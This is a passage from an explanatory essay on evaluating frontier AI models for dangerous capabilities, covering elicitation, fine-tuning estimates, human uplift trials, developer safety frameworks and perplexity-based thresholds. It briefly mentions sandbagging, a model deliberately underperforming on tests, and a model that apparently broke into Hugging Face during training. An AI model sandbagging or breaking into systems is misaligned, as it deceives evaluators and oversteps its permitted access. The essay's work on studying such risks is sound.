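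Testing each step separately can also make the whole task look easier than it is. Each test normally starts with correct inputs, while a model working alone has to build on its own earlier output, including any mistakes. At least one test should therefore cover the whole process, using a harmless task of the same length and structure.

### Measuring how fast the model improves

A single attempt without help measures what a model can do today for a careless user. A determined user would find the relevant papers, connect useful software and try again. An evaluator can copy this by testing the model several times with increasing help:

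- with only a description of the task
- with the best available documents
- with software tools, a way to keep notes and much more time
- after fine-tuning on a small number of examples from the field, then on larger numbers

How much a model improves after reading about the field matters as much as its final score. A model that goes from 5% to 60% after reading three papers is more worrying than one that stays at 30% after reading the same papers, because the first model mainly lacked information that somebody could give it.

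The evaluator can also use fine-tuning to estimate how much data an attacker would need. Suppose the model scores 20% after training on 100 examples, 35% after 1,000 and 50% after 10,000. If each tenfold increase keeps adding 15 points, reaching 80% would take a million examples. The evaluator can then consider whether anyone could collect that many in the field. This may be possible for computer code, but it is almost certainly impossible for a laboratory technique that only a few groups use.

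This gives a better upper estimate than a single attempt without training, but the true limit could be higher. For example, an evaluator who tested GPT-6 Astra on unfamiliar games without its memory features would have badly underestimated it. The gap between the simple and full training runs in the Bridgewater study showed that fine-tuning also takes skill.

How much help evaluators should give a model during a test depends on who might misuse it. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can fine-tune it freely, whereas an ordinary customer may only be able to supply documents and tools. The most thorough public test that includes training is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible before releasing its weights.

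These tests are themselves risky, because the evaluator may have to collect hazardous documents or create a dangerous model. Testing in a harmless substitute field avoids this risk, but it brings back the uncertainty of testing a related skill instead of the dangerous one.

### Comparing the model with people

A model's score of 60% means little if nobody knows what a competent person would score. In a field without a benchmark, the evaluator can give the model and experts the same realistic task. If the model does as well as the experts, it might replace expertise that is now hard to find.

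Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. It applies if a well-funded team could use a model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps only hundreds. Comparing the model with average professionals could not establish whether it meets this threshold.

The more realistic danger is often a person using a model, so evaluators also compare people who have the model with people who don't. They have to decide what the second group may use. OpenAI's threshold for helping novices with known biological or chemical threats is relative to the tools available in 2021. For its threshold on new weapons, Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline. A fixed date matters because if evaluators compared each model only with the previous one, small increases could add up to a large one without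 any single release looking serious.

Such trials also need many people. Suppose 5% of novices complete a task without a model and 10% complete it with one. A trial needs about 435 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this doubling. The large laboratory trial of mid-2025 models had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other. Recording how far each person got can reveal a smaller effect, but finding no clear difference in a short trial with 20 participants is not reassuring.

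### Success proves more than failure

If a model completes the real task, it has the capability, provided the answer hadn't leaked and the grading was sound. A failure doesn't prove that the model lacks the capability, because the prompt may have been poor, a tool may have been missing, or the model may have run out of time. The model may also have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI therefore treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a frontier model might do in real use.

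A test can also miss a capability by chance. If a model fails all 20 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. If it fails all 100 attempts, the rate could still be as high as 3%. An attacker who can recognise a success and makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Passing a test of a related skill shows only that a model has that skill, and OpenAI acknowledges that passing its proxy tests does not establish that a model has reached a dangerous threshold. Failing such a test is good evidence against the dangerous capability if the task can't be done without the skill and the evaluator gave the model plenty of help. An evaluator who wants to rule out a danger should therefore look for an essential skill the model still lacks, while one who wants to demonstrate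 a danger needs the closest safe equivalent of the whole task.

Sometimes neither is possible, and the developer has to decide anyway. OpenAI has treated some models as past a threshold because it could not rule out that they were, even without direct evidence. That caution was justified for GPT-6 Astra. In August 2026, OpenAI thought the model might have reached its Critical level for cybersecurity and paused work on it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reports that further tests convinced the company that the model had reached that level. But one case can't show how often such caution would be unnecessary.

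### What the current rules require

Developers' frameworks give much more detail about known risks than about fields that nobody has listed. The table covers the latest company frameworks and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act.

| Framework | Risks not yet on the list | Effort in testing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Anthropic must explain how it chooses which catastrophic risks to assess | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
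| OpenAI, May 2026 | OpenAI uses its own research, outside experts and governments to identify risks | Single rounds of elicitation count as a lower bound, with safety margins |
| Google, April 2026 | Google continues to look for other fields where severe risks may arise | Tests should include the tools and computing power that users are likely to add |
| EU Code, July 2025 | Signatories look beyond four named risks and include open-ended testing | Elicitation must be state of the art and match what realistic misusers could do |

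Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, referred to spending 1% of computing power on elicitation. In October 2024, the company replaced this with a requirement to match the efforts it would expect from potential adversaries, because fixed methods can go out of date. The current wording, "significant effort", is vaguer still and harder for outsiders to check than a percentage.

Anthropic also uses one field to stand in for others. Its policy covers AI systems that could automate research in energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself, but for now the company tests only models' ability to do AI research. It considers this field easier to assess and closer to models' current strengths, and expects that automated AI research could quickly lead to the other dangers. This is a sensible early warning, since general models will probably become good at AI research before weapons research, but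 it would miss a specialised model that was good only at designing weapons.

OpenAI's rules could give an unfamiliar field less protection because nobody knows how to test it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates Tracked Categories, such as biological and chemical capabilities, from Research Categories, which are less well understood. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that a capability must meet five criteria to count as relevant to risk, and one is that OpenAI can measure it. The Research Categories include risks that lack adequate tests, such as sandbagging.

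In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework because it no longer suited the systems the company was building. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risks are acceptable. This requirement could cover an unfamiliar field better than a list of tests, since the developer would have to argue that the model is safe. But the argument would still need evidence, and OpenAI accepts that it can't yet make these cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

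Google tries to be conservative in its assessments because other people may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into testing it. It makes an exception for AI research, because it doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than a leading AI company does. It can also use its own rate of progress in AI research as evidence.

The UK AI Security Institute's published approach from 2024 combines automated tests, experts who try to misuse the model, studies of how much a model helps people, and tests of models working as agents. This mix suits an unfamiliar field fairly well because the methods have different weaknesses. However, the approach does not oblige developers to act on the results, and the institute depends largely on their cooperation and cannot block a release.

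### Is general capability too blunt a trigger?

A developer could avoid much of this difficulty by requiring safeguards whenever a model reaches a certain level of general capability, whatever field the danger might be in. The idea has become prominent since November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, where lower is better. Pachocki hopes the measure will inform shared safety standards.

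A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. It would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, dismisses this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The main objection to using perplexity alone is that it misses important differences between models. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports a reply from Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss (the logarithm of perplexity), at about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of general capability. The difference comes from training after pretraining, which perplexity does not measure.

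Kaplan also points out that each company measures perplexity on its own private code, so the figures aren't comparable. A limit on pretraining alone might push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures, and quotes a METR commentator who thinks it is better than computing power alone.

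A broader index avoids the problem with GPT-4o and o1, but a general score still may not reflect a specific dangerous capability. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly the same general score but differed greatly in their success at writing exploits. A DNA model such as Evo 2 would not register on the index at all.

Evaluators should use a model's general capability to decide when to test it in a dangerous field, then use the test results to decide what to do about it. Suppose general capability and skill in the field correlate at 0.68, and the top 5% of models in that field are dangerous. If evaluators tested the top half of models by general capability, they would examine about 97% of the dangerous ones. If they restricted the top 5% by general capability without testing them in the field, they would catch only 37% of the dangerous models, and 63% of the models they restricted would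 be harmless in that field.

Google already uses general capability in roughly this way. It conducts a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it considers general benchmark scores, among other things, to decide whether the model has changed enough to need another full assessment.

Developers can also base precautions on a model's general capability, which doesn't require knowing the field. OpenAI now requires close monitoring during reinforcement learning for every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20% to the computing cost, but it might have caught the model that broke into Hugging Face.

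Anthropic has a trigger based on the speed of general progress, which applies if the company observes or expects AI capabilities improving at twice the usual rate and automated research is a plausible cause. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing power, doubling the rate would make it an 81-fold increase, because two years' progress would fit into one.

Evaluators can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold even when the threshold is numerical. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the early-warning threshold already.
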